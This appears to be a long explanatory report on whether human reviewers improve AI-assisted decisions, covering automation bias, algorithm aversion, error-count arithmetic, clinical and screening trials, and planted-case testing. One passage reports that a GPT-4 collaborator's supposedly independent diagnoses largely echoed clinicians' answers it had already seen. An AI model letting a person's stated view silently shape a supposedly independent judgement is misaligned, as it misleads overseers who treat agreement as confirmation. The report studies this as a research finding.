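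Findings conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts ten seconds for half of the images, and the experts abandoned a correct judgement equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each). However, they moved closer to the AI's estimates under time pressure, and when they accepted wrong advice, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points instead of 19. Other researchers have found more reliance on automation under time pressure in some tasks and less in others. A countdown also differs from the pressure of a long queue, which pathologists and caseworkers usually face.

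Expertise generally reduces automation bias, though not reliably. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine recruited participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, where workers earn more if they work fast. These participants often knew nothing about the subject.

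The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no incentive to check properly. That can't explain why so many pilots shut down an engine, or why experienced radiologists lost 37 points. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth, and it made no clear difference. But the bonus was only 75 pence, and they suspect that most participants were already trying.

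Researchers also disagree about whether attitudes to AI matter. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct suggestions. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors. But Kahn and colleagues found no significant link between automation bias and participants' trust in, knowledge of or experience with AI. This may be because a general opinion about AI matters less when people have seconds to judge a picture than when they can take a minute over a table.

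Studies also conflict on the effect of first impressions. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, expecting these to build trust. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, which had no effect on how people handled the next seven. Three suggestions may be too few to affect people's trust.

Reliability itself seems to increase the bias. People make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite. This makes it hard to apply the experiments to real work. The researchers put errors in 12 of 40 mammograms, 3 of 6 medical cases and 4 of 7 emissions tables, but the agency's system is wrong in only 1 of 20 claims. Its caseworkers might therefore miss a larger share of the errors than people do in a laboratory.

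#### Accountability

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether airline pilots in a simulator would check automation more carefully if they had to answer for the result. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers couldn't assign that feeling at random, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

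Students in the flight experiment who saw the aid as a way to offload responsibility likewise made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as people who worked alone. The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. An agency that adds a second signature to each refusal without taking other work away from the second caseworker could also see no drop in errors.

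Mosier and colleagues also found that, when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" signs that had not been there. A caseworker who says she checked the payslip before confirming a refusal may be sincere but mistaken.

### Algorithm aversion

People can also trust a system too little, a problem known as algorithm aversion, which NIST's Generative AI Profile warns about. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, even if it does better than humans overall. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement.

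In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues report far more aversion than automation bias. By their count, the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of their rounds and the public did so in 45.1 percent. The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice but apparently no better at accepting correct advice.

These percentages probably overstate aversion, however, because they seem to include rounds in which the participant was already right and the AI agreed, leaving no reason to switch. The 702 members of the public each did five easy rounds, with AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes roughly 1,560 easy rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues base their percentages on 1,592. That number should have been much smaller if they had counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. They also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident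 in it and not because they distrust the AI.

Beck and colleagues' experiment offers clearer evidence that people reject good advice. In one table, the suggested emissions figure for the company BlackBerry was right, but participants could recognise this only if they understood two ways of accounting for electricity. Only 21 percent accepted it. Many of the same people accepted wrong figures in other tables that required knowledge of the rules. They made both kinds of mistake because they couldn't tell which suggestions were right, not because they were too trusting or too suspicious in general.

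One person can also trust a system in one area and distrust it in another. Suppose a caseworker once caught the agency's system inventing a medical report. She now changes one in ten of its correct decisions on disability claims. She has never seen it get an income wrong, so she confirms those decisions without looking. If 200 of the 1,000 daily claims concern disability and the errors are evenly spread, she wrongly changes 19 correct decisions and misses all 40 errors in the other claims. She would do better if she knew which kinds of claim the system gets wrong.

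### Is it a bias to trust a system that is usually right?

Relying on a good system can be rational, and a critic could object that much of what researchers call automation bias is rational reliance. Suppose a caseworker gets 90 percent of claims right without help, the agency's system gets 95 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 140 of 1,000 claims. The system will be right on 95 of those and she will be right on 45. If she always defers to the system, she will make 50 wrong decisions instead of 100. Yet a researcher who counted the correct judgements she abandoned would record 45 cases of automation bias.

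If she has time to read the documents and gets 98 percent of claims right, she and the system will disagree on 68 claims, and she will be right on 49 of them. Deferring to the system would then be a mistake. Whether deference is sensible therefore depends on who is more likely to be right when they disagree.

The experiments give this objection some support. In the aircraft task, members of the public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. Rosbach and colleagues' experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own, which is roughly how a rational person would treat an equally good independent adviser. On average, the experts' estimates did get closer to the truth.

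Even in the flight experiment, students did better overall with the computer aid. Across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 on average and students without it to 83.68, according to Skitka. Those with the aid got about 11 more events right when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. Skitka and colleagues emphasise in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed.

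But the students could have done better still. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't, so they should have followed the gauges and map when the two conflicted. Overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed it. On average, they thought it gave the right instruction 82 percent of the time, when it was actually right 94 percent of the time. Someone who believes that nearly one instruction in five is wrong has a good reason to check the gauge. Checking took attention away from the joystick, which may be why many students didn't do it, but students with the aid tracked the target no better than students without it.

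People who rely on an adviser rationally should also take into account evidence of how good it is. Kahn and colleagues told participants in some rounds that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in others that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the well-tested adviser (8.5 percent, against 4.6). The public changed theirs about equally often for both (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The cadets' behaviour fits the objection fairly well, but the public's doesn't.

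Skipping a check can be reasonable too, since checking takes time. At the agency, a caseworker who opens claims at random needs about two hours to find one error. That may be too long to spend on an error that delays a small payment by a day, but not on one that leads to an eviction.

The objection is weakest for overseers. A doctor who uses an AI system for a second opinion wants to be right as often as possible, and deferring to a better judge can achieve that. But the agency already gets the system's 95 percent accuracy without a caseworker. It employs her to catch the errors in the other 5 percent of cases, and if she accepts every recommendation, she catches none of them, even if accepting was the best bet each time.

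## Does adding a human reviewer improve decisions?

A caseworker who accepts every recommendation does not make the results worse. If she overrides some, she can make the results better or worse, because some of the recommendations she overrides were right.

### When review reduces errors

Let e be the system's error rate, H the reviewers' catch rate and F their false override rate. In a yes-or-no decision, every change either turns a wrong answer into a right one or does the opposite. The reviewers correct a share H of the wrong decisions and spoil a share F of the right ones, so review lowers the number of errors only if:

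H × e > F × (1 − e)

This condition comes from simple counting, not from a published study. It leaves out staff time and assumes that each claim has one right answer.

At the benefits agency, the error rate e is 5 percent. Suppose the caseworkers' catch rate H is 60 percent and their false override rate F is 5 percent. They correct 30 of the 50 errors but wrongly change about 47 of the 950 right decisions, so the number of errors rises from 50 to about 67 a day. Because right decisions are 19 times as common as wrong ones, the caseworkers reduce errors only if H is more than 19 times F. With H at 60 percent, F has to be below about 3.2 percent.

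The condition also requires more than half of all changes to be improvements. Here the caseworkers change about 77 decisions a day, and only 30 of those changes are improvements.

A more accurate system makes the condition harder to meet. If the software company cut the error rate to 2.5 percent, the same caseworkers would correct 15 errors a day and introduce about 49 new ones. They would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than 7.7 percent of the time.

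The agency can avoid this by choosing which claims the caseworkers review. Suppose half of the 50 errors are wrong refusals, and H and F stay the same whichever claims the caseworkers see.

| Claims reviewed | Errors among them | Corrected | Created | Errors left that day | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 47 | 67 | 100 hours |
| The 300 refusals | 25 | 15 | 14 | 49 | 30 hours |
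| The 135 claims that the alarm flags | 40 | 24 | 5 | 31 | 13.5 hours |

The same caseworkers do harm when they check every claim but a lot of good when they check only the flagged ones. In practice, F might be higher for flagged claims, since a warning makes people expect an error. But it would have to exceed 25 percent before reviewing them did more harm than good.

### When a missed error costs more

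Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If a missed error does more harm than a wrong override, review can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of errors. With H at 60 percent and F at 5 percent, the caseworkers create about 1.6 errors for each one they correct, so review reduces harm only if a missed error is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrong override. If it is three times as bad, the harm falls from 150 units a day without review to about 107 with it.

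This ratio is hard to apply when caseworkers review everything, because a wrong override can also be a wrong refusal. It is easier to apply when they review only refusals, because every error they miss is then a wrong refusal and every correct decision they override becomes a wrong payment. The agency only has to decide how much worse it is to refuse someone who qualifies than to pay someone who doesn't.

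### People and AI together

Research syntheses usually compare overall performance instead of estimating H and F. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, and gains were significantly greater in content-creation tasks. Combinations did better than either partner alone when the human was the stronger one, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

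The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, screen and code the studies. Almost none of the 420 papers they included were in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself.

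An organisation can therefore truthfully report that AI improved its staff's decisions even if the AI alone would have made better ones. The benefits agency already has the system, so the relevant comparison is with the system alone.

Neither average predicts what would happen at a particular agency, because results varied widely between experiments and many participants were using AI as an adviser, not checking a system that would otherwise act by itself. Comparing combinations with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone also makes the combinations look slightly worse than they are, because the higher score tends to be partly luck. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some coding errors may remain.

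*AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This is only a correlation, but it fits the arithmetic above. A caseworker who redoes all of the system's work has 950 chances a day to change a right decision to a wrong one, far more than a caseworker who handles only the cases the system does badly.

### A trial with clinicians

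How people and AI exchange their views can also matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an earlier randomised trial, access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' diagnostic scores (76 percent with it, 74 without), although the model alone scored 92 percent. In a 2026 study, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. It compared its own diagnoses with the clinician's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both.

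The 70 clinicians had an hour for up to six cases. One group saw the AI's opinion first, while the other wrote down an answer before seeing it.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 75% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The differences among the last three rows could be due to chance. The trial therefore gives good evidence that this AI helped clinicians, but no evidence that the clinicians improved on the AI.

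The 75 percent is an imperfect baseline because the study had no separate group without AI. It comes from the first answers of the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion second, so part of their later gain may come from looking at the case again. In effect, the AI was reviewing the clinicians here. After they saw its opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

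The clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although earlier research on automation bias would suggest asking people for their own view first. The AI may have been the better judge in most cases, so that being swayed by it helped on average. Being swayed would not help an overseer whose job is to find the AI's mistakes.

The clinician's diagnoses could also influence the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had already seen them, and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. If the agency asks caseworkers to decide a claim before seeing the system's answer, it should also keep their answer from the system, because otherwise agreement between the two may be only weak evidence that the answer is right.

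Everett and colleagues call the trial exploratory. The clinicians worked from written cases that included all the facts, which they wouldn't have with a real patient. They also had more experience with AI than the participants in the earlier trial, so the new workflow may not explain the whole improvement.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

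Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, because finding more cancers at screening is less useful if just as many appear afterwards. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without, and it cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

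ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news release, describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12 percent reduction. But the confidence interval runs from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The trial shows that the new arrangement was not much worse on this measure, and it may have been better.

The higher catch rate also calls for some caution. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years (82 against 93), so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within that time. Finding them early may save lives or lead to treatment that some women never needed. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

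MASAI is still much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, because its radiologists were screening real patients. It supports moving human attention to the riskiest cases. It doesn't show what the radiologists added to the AI, since no group had AI alone, and Gommers says the results do not support replacing radiologists. In a separate study of old mammograms, the version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers that screening had found. The other 13 percent would have gone to a single radiologist, who would still have had to spot them.

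The Swedish trial's lesson for the benefits agency is partly the reverse of what a supporter of review might expect, because Sweden started with two readers for everyone and safely removed one from most cases. The agency has no reviewers and wants to know whether to add one. The trial also tested one AI system, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. England is starting a larger test with nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

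### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

The total number of errors doesn't show who is affected by them. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether people correct a system that favours one group. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

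The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much borrowed money to return. Each professional made 12 choices and earned more by picking someone who had done more sums or returned more money. One group decided without AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned this third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

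The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so the warning made no visible difference. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not remove the bias in favour of Germans.

Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly because of their own preferences, such as Germans preferring German applicants. So people can often reject a system's advice and still pass on its bias, while adding some of their own.

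Most of them would also have earned significantly more by always following the AI, so their overrides made the choices less accurate. However, the researchers had trained the AI on the same applicants, which probably made it look more accurate than it would be on new ones.

The experiment is less conclusive about people whose job is to prevent discrimination, because it paid participants to pick the best performer and gave them no reward for being fair. But many real overseers are in a similar position. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and build a wider system that includes monitoring results. At the benefits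 agency, this would mean comparing H and F for different groups of claimants as well as overall.

### Can reviewers lose their skill?

The catch rate can also change over time. Caseworkers who seldom decide claims by themselves may get worse at recognising wrong decisions. With F at 2 percent, review at the agency reduces errors only if H is above 38 percent, so if H fell from 60 percent to 35 percent, review would increase errors.

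The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

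This was an observational before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument, which could strongly affect how much the doctors found. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

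Doctors at the same centres who were using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, according to Healthcare in Europe. That is lower than the rate before the centres had any AI, although such tools have generally raised detection in randomised trials. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors' skills declined less than it seems.

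*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no such decline at a single centre over three years. Among 4,712 patients, detection without AI held steady, and it improved among doctors who had already been good at it. Both studies were observational, so the question remains open. But they give an agency reason to keep measuring how well its caseworkers decide claims without the system.

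### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws requiring a human reviewer can cause harm even when the reviewer doesn't. He examined 41 policies from around the world, some of which restrict solely automated decisions, some emphasise human discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input. All assume that people can oversee algorithms well, but he finds that most of the evidence contradicts this. In several parts of the US, for example, judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention.

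His second objection, which follows from the first, is that lawmakers who believe a reviewer will catch the errors worry less about whether the system should be in use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that it did not determine the sentence. Green sees a contradiction in this ruling. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

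Green also shares Elish's worry that a reviewer gives the people in charge someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he also said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green places the main responsibility on the leaders who chose the system and the companies that supplied it.

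The break-even condition adds to Green's case. Reviewers are most likely to reduce errors when the system makes many, but Green would say that an agency should repair or abandon such a system. When the system makes few errors, reviewers can easily introduce more than they correct.

He proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. First, the agency has to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. It should rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, it should assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could largely handle decisions that need little discretion, such as whether an income is below a limit. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In intermediate cases, people should decide alone unless evidence shows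 that the algorithm improves their decisions.

If the plan relies on reviewers, the agency has to show by experiment that they can do the job, first with ordinary people and then with the kind of staff it employs. In the second stage, the agency publishes its case and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. Green models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

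### Replies to Green

Oversight sometimes works. Green himself cites a study of a child welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine gives further examples, including people who took over from an autonomous car in danger. It agrees that oversight often fails, and concludes that the law should require tests of human oversight. Green takes a similar position, since he doesn't want to abolish reviewers, only to make agencies prove that reviewers help.

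His criticism is also narrower than its title suggests. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. That definition excludes an overseer who suspends a faulty system, an auditor who discovers a pattern of wrong refusals, and the sorting of cases in MASAI. A system that makes few errors overall can still make many in some groups of cases, such as the agency's flagged claims. Reviewers can be useful there even if they would do harm elsewhere.

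Some roles on Crootof and colleagues' list, such as protecting dignity, don't depend on accuracy, and they are also a fair argument for having reviewers. But if review adds 17 wrong decisions a day, the agency should say that it accepts those errors to protect dignity. It should also ask whether a caseworker who is available to explain decisions could provide the same benefit without changing correct ones.

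Institutional oversight also has weaknesses. An agency that wants to buy a system has a reason to design an easy test, and a council may approve a system that harms a small group with few votes. Reviewers who do well in a laboratory may do worse when they face a long queue of cases, which is partly why Green wants monitoring to continue after launch. Even a well-run approval process doesn't correct mistakes in individual cases, so a claimant who is wrongly refused would still need someone who can reverse the decision.

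Better training and design might answer his first objection, and he accepts that some improvement is likely. But they wouldn't answer his claim that some systems are unjust no matter how accurate they are. If a government uses an algorithm to enforce a cruel benefit rule, even a perfect reviewer would only make sure that the algorithm applies the rule correctly to everyone.

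## How can oversight be tested and improved?

Green wants agencies to show by experiment that their reviewers help. The most direct way is to add cases with known answers to a reviewer's queue, without identifying them, and record how she handles them. Her mistakes also suggest what support she needs, because a reviewer who can't recognise an error needs different support from one who suspects an error and lets it pass.

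### A test with planted cases

Suppose the benefits agency wants to test one of its reviewers.

1. Two experienced caseworkers separately decide several hundred old claims from the documents. The agency keeps the claims on which they agree.
2. It picks 240 of these and attaches a right decision to 200 and a wrong one to 40. It copies the wrong ones from real errors that appeals and audits have revealed, and includes wrong payments as well as wrong refusals.
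3. It changes the names and dates, and adds 12 of the claims a day to the reviewer's normal queue for 20 working days. She doesn't know which claims they are, and the software stops any letter or payment from going out.
4. The agency counts how many of the wrong decisions she corrected and how many of the right ones she overturned, and then shows her the errors she missed.

A reviewer who corrects 24 of 40 wrong decisions and overturns 10 of 200 right ones has a catch rate of 60 percent and a false override rate of 5 percent.

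Forty errors is a small sample, so the 95 percent confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 45 to 74 percent. The agency would need about 370 planted errors to narrow this to five points either way. The interval for her false override rate is narrower, at about 3 to 9 percent, but it matters more because correct decisions are so common. If she reviewed all 1,000 daily claims, she would correct between 22 and 37 errors and create between 26 and 85, so the test can't show whether her work reduces the number of errors.

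A reviewer's score on a test with planted errors can depend as much on which errors are planted as on the reviewer. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught 82 percent of simple slips and 31 percent of errors in applying the rules. At those rates, a reviewer would catch 69 percent of 40 planted errors if 30 were simple slips and 10 were errors in applying the rules, but 44 percent if those numbers were reversed.

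*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a test in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

An average can also hide the most serious mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical school where many candidates with high overall marks had missed steps essential to patient safety. The agency should therefore keep a separate count of errors that could lead to a claimant losing their home.

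#### Planted threats at airports

Many airports test their baggage screeners this way year-round. Software projects an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these planted threats, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years.

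About 100 planted threats per person were enough for a first impression of which screeners were stronger, as long as the average screener found fewer than 90 percent of them. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter level of reliability when a result has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took 214 planted threats on average. By that standard, the benefits agency shouldn't discipline a reviewer based on only 40 planted errors. It could still pool the results of five reviewers, which would narrow the margin of error for their average catch rate to about seven percentage points.

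The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who did well on planted threats were more likely to find these too, which is good evidence that the planted threats measure a real skill. But screeners found only 79 percent of the real items in baggage, a smaller share than they found of the planted ones. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may recognise images they have seen before. Planted claims could be too easy to spot for the same reasons, for example if the agency reuses them or forgets to change a date.

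Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate because the system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners stopped, and screeners stopped many of these for harmless reasons such as too much liquid. The researchers also warn that a screener who learns that a bag contains no planted threat may wrongly assume it contains no threat at all.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to understand how people find an AI system's errors. Suppose that each decision looks wrong to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong decisions look worse than right ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer overrides a decision when it looks worse than some threshold.

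Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and her criterion, c, is the position of her threshold. With H as the catch rate and F as the false override rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, 0.25 for 60 percent and −1.64 for 5 percent. The reviewer in the test therefore has a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.7. A d′ of zero would mean that she can't tell wrong decisions from right ones at all. A positive c means that she leans towards confirming. (If someone catches every planted error, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to the catches and half a case to the misses.)

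| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the test | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| One who is quicker to object | 83% | 17% | 1.9 | 0 |
| One who is mostly guessing | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

A test that counted only caught errors would give the top score to the reviewer who objects more readily. But if she reviewed all 1,000 claims, she would correct about 41 errors and create about 162 new ones.

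A reviewer with low sensitivity needs to see the difference between right and wrong decisions more clearly. Gaube and colleagues say the reasons people miss problems include bad interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. Suppose the agency puts the payslip next to the system's income figure, and this raises the tested reviewer's d′ from 1.9 to 2.9 while her criterion stays the same. She would then catch 77 percent of errors and wrongly change 1.6 percent of right decisions. Reviewing every decision would cut the day's errors from 50 to about 26, whereas before the change it raised them to 67.

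If the problem is the reviewer's criterion for overriding the system, more knowledge won't necessarily help. She may notice that an income looks odd but still confirm the refusal because an override takes 15 minutes of paperwork. The agency then has to change the paperwork, the targets or what she expects to find.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the value that leaves the fewest errors is ln((1 − e)/e)/d′, where e is the error rate. For the tested reviewer and a random claim, this is about 1.55, so she should be much more reluctant to override than she is. At that value, she would catch only 27 percent of errors but create very few new ones, and the daily total of errors would fall to about 42. Among claims flagged by the agency's alarm, where 30 percent of decisions are wrong, the best value is about 0.46. Her actual criterion of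 0.7 is close to that, so the agency could improve its results more by changing which claims she sees than by changing her criterion.

Langer and colleagues point out that someone must choose a standard of fairness before applying the theory to unfair decisions, because otherwise nobody can say which decisions the reviewer should have caught.

#### How an interface can move the criterion

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether the design of an AI tool changes how much evidence people want. They showed 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups saw recommendations that were right 70 percent of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, another also got an explanation, and the third also got tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the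 evidence but got no recommendation.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But all three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. This threshold, called the criterion, fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. For scale, a shift of 0.34 would take the agency's reviewer from catching 60 percent of errors to 72 percent, and from wrongly changing 5 percent of correct decisions to nearly 10 percent. The group without recommendations had about the same criterion as people with no AI.

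If the agency measured only accuracy, it would miss a change like this, because two screen designs could produce the same number of mistakes even if one led to more wrong refusals and the other to more wrong payments.

We can learn less from the experiment about how readily people override an AI. A "hit" here meant recognising a theme, but in the planted-case test it means correcting a wrong decision, and in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) it means accepting correct advice. Values of d′ and c from different papers are therefore often not comparable. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task were more sensitive but did not differ in their criterion. But their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

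### Which remedies work?

#### Deciding before seeing the answer

A reviewer who has to give her own judgement before seeing the system's can't simply agree with it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier research, describes measures like this as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias in one-off decisions. However, three such measures failed in a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. They worked particularly badly for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

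Asking people why the AI might be wrong has reduced over-reliance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). But people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, and a frustrated reviewer may type anything to get to the next step.

Exploring the evidence without a recommendation takes much longer. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per decision this way, compared with 28.9 seconds when they simply received a recommendation. At the agency, an independent decision takes 12 minutes instead of six, so using this method for the 135 flagged claims would take 27 hours of work a day instead of 13.5.

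An agency that has caseworkers judge claims independently of the AI should also use those judgements in its final decisions. *Beyond AI advice* reports better accuracy from combining separate human and AI judgements than from having the AI advise the human. The agency could accept their shared decision when the caseworker and the AI agree, and send the other claims to a senior caseworker.

#### Explanations

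In some experiments, AI explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. For example, a caseworker can check "Income of 24,000, from page 2 of the payslip" by opening page 2, but "This claim resembles earlier refusals" gives her nothing to check.

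Some explanations describe the system's record rather than the case. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations, made exactly half of them correct, and generated the charts at random.

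Accuracy stayed at about 60 percent throughout. When participants worked alone, the gap in each person's accuracy between Black and white candidates averaged 26.6 points. It fell to 16.7 points with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. The gap between male and female candidates fell similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

A simpler explanation is that a gap based on a few decisions is large by chance alone, and participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as without AI. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time for every group would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. These figures are close to what the researchers found. They ran a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers of decisions harmless, but this calculation suggests that the charts may have had no effect on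 fairness.

The cost is clearer. Participants rated the tool's usability at 72.8 out of 100 with the AI alone and 65.2 with the chart.

#### Showing how uncertain the system is

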